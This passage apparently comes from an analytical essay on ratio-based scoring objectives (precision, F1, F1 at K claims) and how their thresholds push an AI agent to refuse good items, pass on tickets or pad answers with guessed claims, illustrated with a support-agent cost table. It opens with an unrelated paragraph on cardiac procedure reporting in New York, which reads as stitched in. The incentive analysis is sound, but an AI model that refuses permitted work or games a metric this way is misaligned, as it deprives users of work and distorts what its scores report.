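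Some of this increase would probably have happened anyway. Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) describes another study, in which use of the procedure rose by 28% in New York and 9% in states that had not changed their policy. New York's rate was still lower than theirs. Excluding patients in shock also means the published figures no longer measure how well hospitals treat them, and it may give doctors a reason to classify borderline patients as in shock.

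The separate filter that Zhang, Wang and colleagues use also means that the language model doesn't decide when to abstain, but the model has to answer everything first. If the model has already learned to abstain, a filter can only reduce its coverage further, because the filter can't recover an answer the model never gave.

### Combine precision with recall

Precision ignores what an agent leaves out, so researchers often combine it with recall, the share of the correct items that the agent accepts. The usual combination is F1, the harmonic mean of the two. If the agent accepts A items, of which C are correct, and there are M correct items altogether, precision is C/A and recall is C/M. Then

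F1 = 2/(A/C + M/C) = 2C/(A + M).

F1 is therefore also a ratio, like SimpleQA's F-score. The agent controls A but not M. Let F be the highest F1 that it can reach. By the fractional programming theorem, the best policy maximises

2C − F(A + M).

Accepting an item with probability p of being correct adds 2p − F to this on average, so the agent should accept the item if p > F/2. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves this rule for classifiers whose probabilities are accurate.

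F1's threshold is half the best attainable F1, while plain precision's threshold is the best attainable precision, so F1 is much less likely to make an agent refuse good items. But F1 can't be more than 1, so its threshold can't be more than 50%, which is too low wherever a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

The threshold also depends on the other items. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being correct. The agent should accept it if it is the most promising item in its batch, but reject it in a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, because the best F1 there is about 2/3 and so the threshold is about 1/3.

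A classifier that can't tell correct items from incorrect ones maximizes its expected F1 by accepting everything. Suppose 1% of items are correct and the classifier gives each one a probability of 1%. If it accepts everything, its F1 is 2 × 0.01/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.0198. The best policy is to accept any item whose probability is above half the maximum F1. Half of 0.0198 is just under 1%, so the classifier should accept everything, even though 99% of the items are incorrect.

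Lipton and colleagues show how this can happen in practice with a system that labels medical articles by subject, choosing from 26,853 labels. If the system is scored by its average F1 over all labels and loses the information it needs to recognise a rare label, it scores best by assigning that label often.

Other versions of the score have the same structure. The F-beta score uses β to set how much recall matters, and its threshold is F/(1 + β²). Setting β to 0 gives the threshold for precision, and setting it to 1 gives the threshold for F1. The designer can shift the threshold by changing β but still doesn't choose it directly, because it also depends on F. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) places the F-beta scores in a wider family of ratios whose numerator and denominator are both weighted sums of right and wrong decisions. *Consistent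 Multiclass Algorithms for Complex Metrics and Constraints* (2022) proves a version of the fractional programming theorem for such ratios.

For the support agent, M is the 740 tickets it would resolve if it tried them all. F1 is highest when the agent keeps 900 tickets, at 1,440/1,640 or 0.88, which sets the threshold at 44%. This gives the right decisions, but only because 44% happens to be close to 40%. The company would also struggle to measure M, because it can't see whether the agent would have resolved the tickets it passed on. It could estimate M by making the agent attempt a random sample of all tickets.

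### F1 at K claims

M is even harder to know for a long answer, because nobody can list every true fact the answer might contain. Wei and colleagues (2024), who developed the claim checker SAFE, replaced M with a chosen number, K. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes K as the number of supported claims beyond which a user no longer cares about recall.

If S of an answer's T claims are supported, precision is S/T. Recall is S/K until S reaches K, and 1 after that. Song and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the two and give an answer with no supported claims a score of zero. The score simplifies to

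- 2S/(T + K) if S is at most K
- 2S/(T + S) if S is at least K.

*FactReasoner* (2025) gives a worked example in which six of an answer's fourteen claims are supported, so its precision is 0.43. If K is 7, the answer's F1 at K is 12/21, or 0.57.

Below K, another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. Once the answer reaches K, recall can't improve, so that chance has to exceed the answer's precision. In that example, if the answer's next claim is supported, the threshold rises from 29% to 47%. This encourages the model to guess freely until it reaches K and then be much more careful.

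K therefore affects how much the model should guess. *FactAlign* (2024) sets K to 100. At that setting, a response with six supported claims out of fourteen would score 0.11, and the model should add any claim with more than about a 5% chance of being supported.

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the models' answers to that type of question. Luo and colleagues use the median number of supported claims. Either way, adding a few models that write long answers to the comparison can raise K and change every other model's score. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call K "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead.

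K is easier to justify when the task determines it. *Precise Information Control* gives the model a list of claims that its answer must include, so K is the length of the list. *Beyond Precision* (2026) collects facts from documents about the question and measures how many of them the answer covers. This also deals with a weakness of F1 at K, which gives a true but irrelevant claim as much credit as a useful one.

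### Three different weeks

The next table shows how much the company saves under each objective in a normal week and two unusual ones. In the first unusual week, a billing error leads to 400 tickets about disputed charges, and there are 200 tickets of every other type. In the second, the mix of tickets is normal, but each failed ticket costs $14 instead of $4, which raises the correct price to 0.7.

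| Objective | Implied price in a normal week | Normal week | More disputes | Costlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved share of tickets kept | 0.95 | At most $2,200 | At most $1,100 | At most $2,000 |
| Resolved share of all tickets | 0 | $3,400 | $1,300 | $800 |
| Correct price for each ticket kept | 0.40 | $3,600 | $2,100 | $2,600 |
| Resolved share, keeping at least 80% | 0.50 | $3,500 | $1,700 | $2,200 |
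| Resolved share, with the dispatcher | 0.40 | $3,400 | $1,900 | $2,600 |
| F1 | 0.44 | $3,600 | $2,100 | $1,800 |

The price does best in every column because the example assumes that the company knows it. If the company didn't notice that failures had become more expensive and left the price at 0.4, it would save only $1,800 in the last column, the same as with F1. The dispatcher's results also assume that someone updates the price.

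The minimum on coverage does badly when disputes increase, because the agent has to keep 200 of them to reach 80%. F1 works with the new mix but doesn't account for the higher penalty for failure, which isn't in its formula. Dividing by all tickets is the simplest rule, and it does reasonably well when the penalty for failure is small and most tickets are easy. In the last column it does worse than the original ratio would if the agent kept every reset.

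### Choosing among them

If the agent can't change D, the company can keep the ratio and concentrate on checking that N measures something useful.

If the agent can change the denominator D, the right objective depends on what a freed unit of D is worth. If that unit can be used to earn the best rate again, like a saved move in the game described by Uribe Muriel and colleagues, the ratio is the right objective. If a freed unit is worth nothing and a failed attempt does no harm, the agent can maximise the numerator N. Most of the cases here fall between these two, and for those someone has to work out how much N a freed unit of D is worth.

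A company that knows what a failed ticket costs can subtract that cost directly. If it doesn't know the cost but has a view on how many tickets the agent should handle, or how often it may fail, it can set a limit, then work out the implied price and check whether it looks reasonable. In the normal week, requiring the agent to keep 80% of tickets implies a price of 0.5, which would be correct if each failure cost $6. If the support manager thinks $4 is closer, the company should raise the minimum to 90%.
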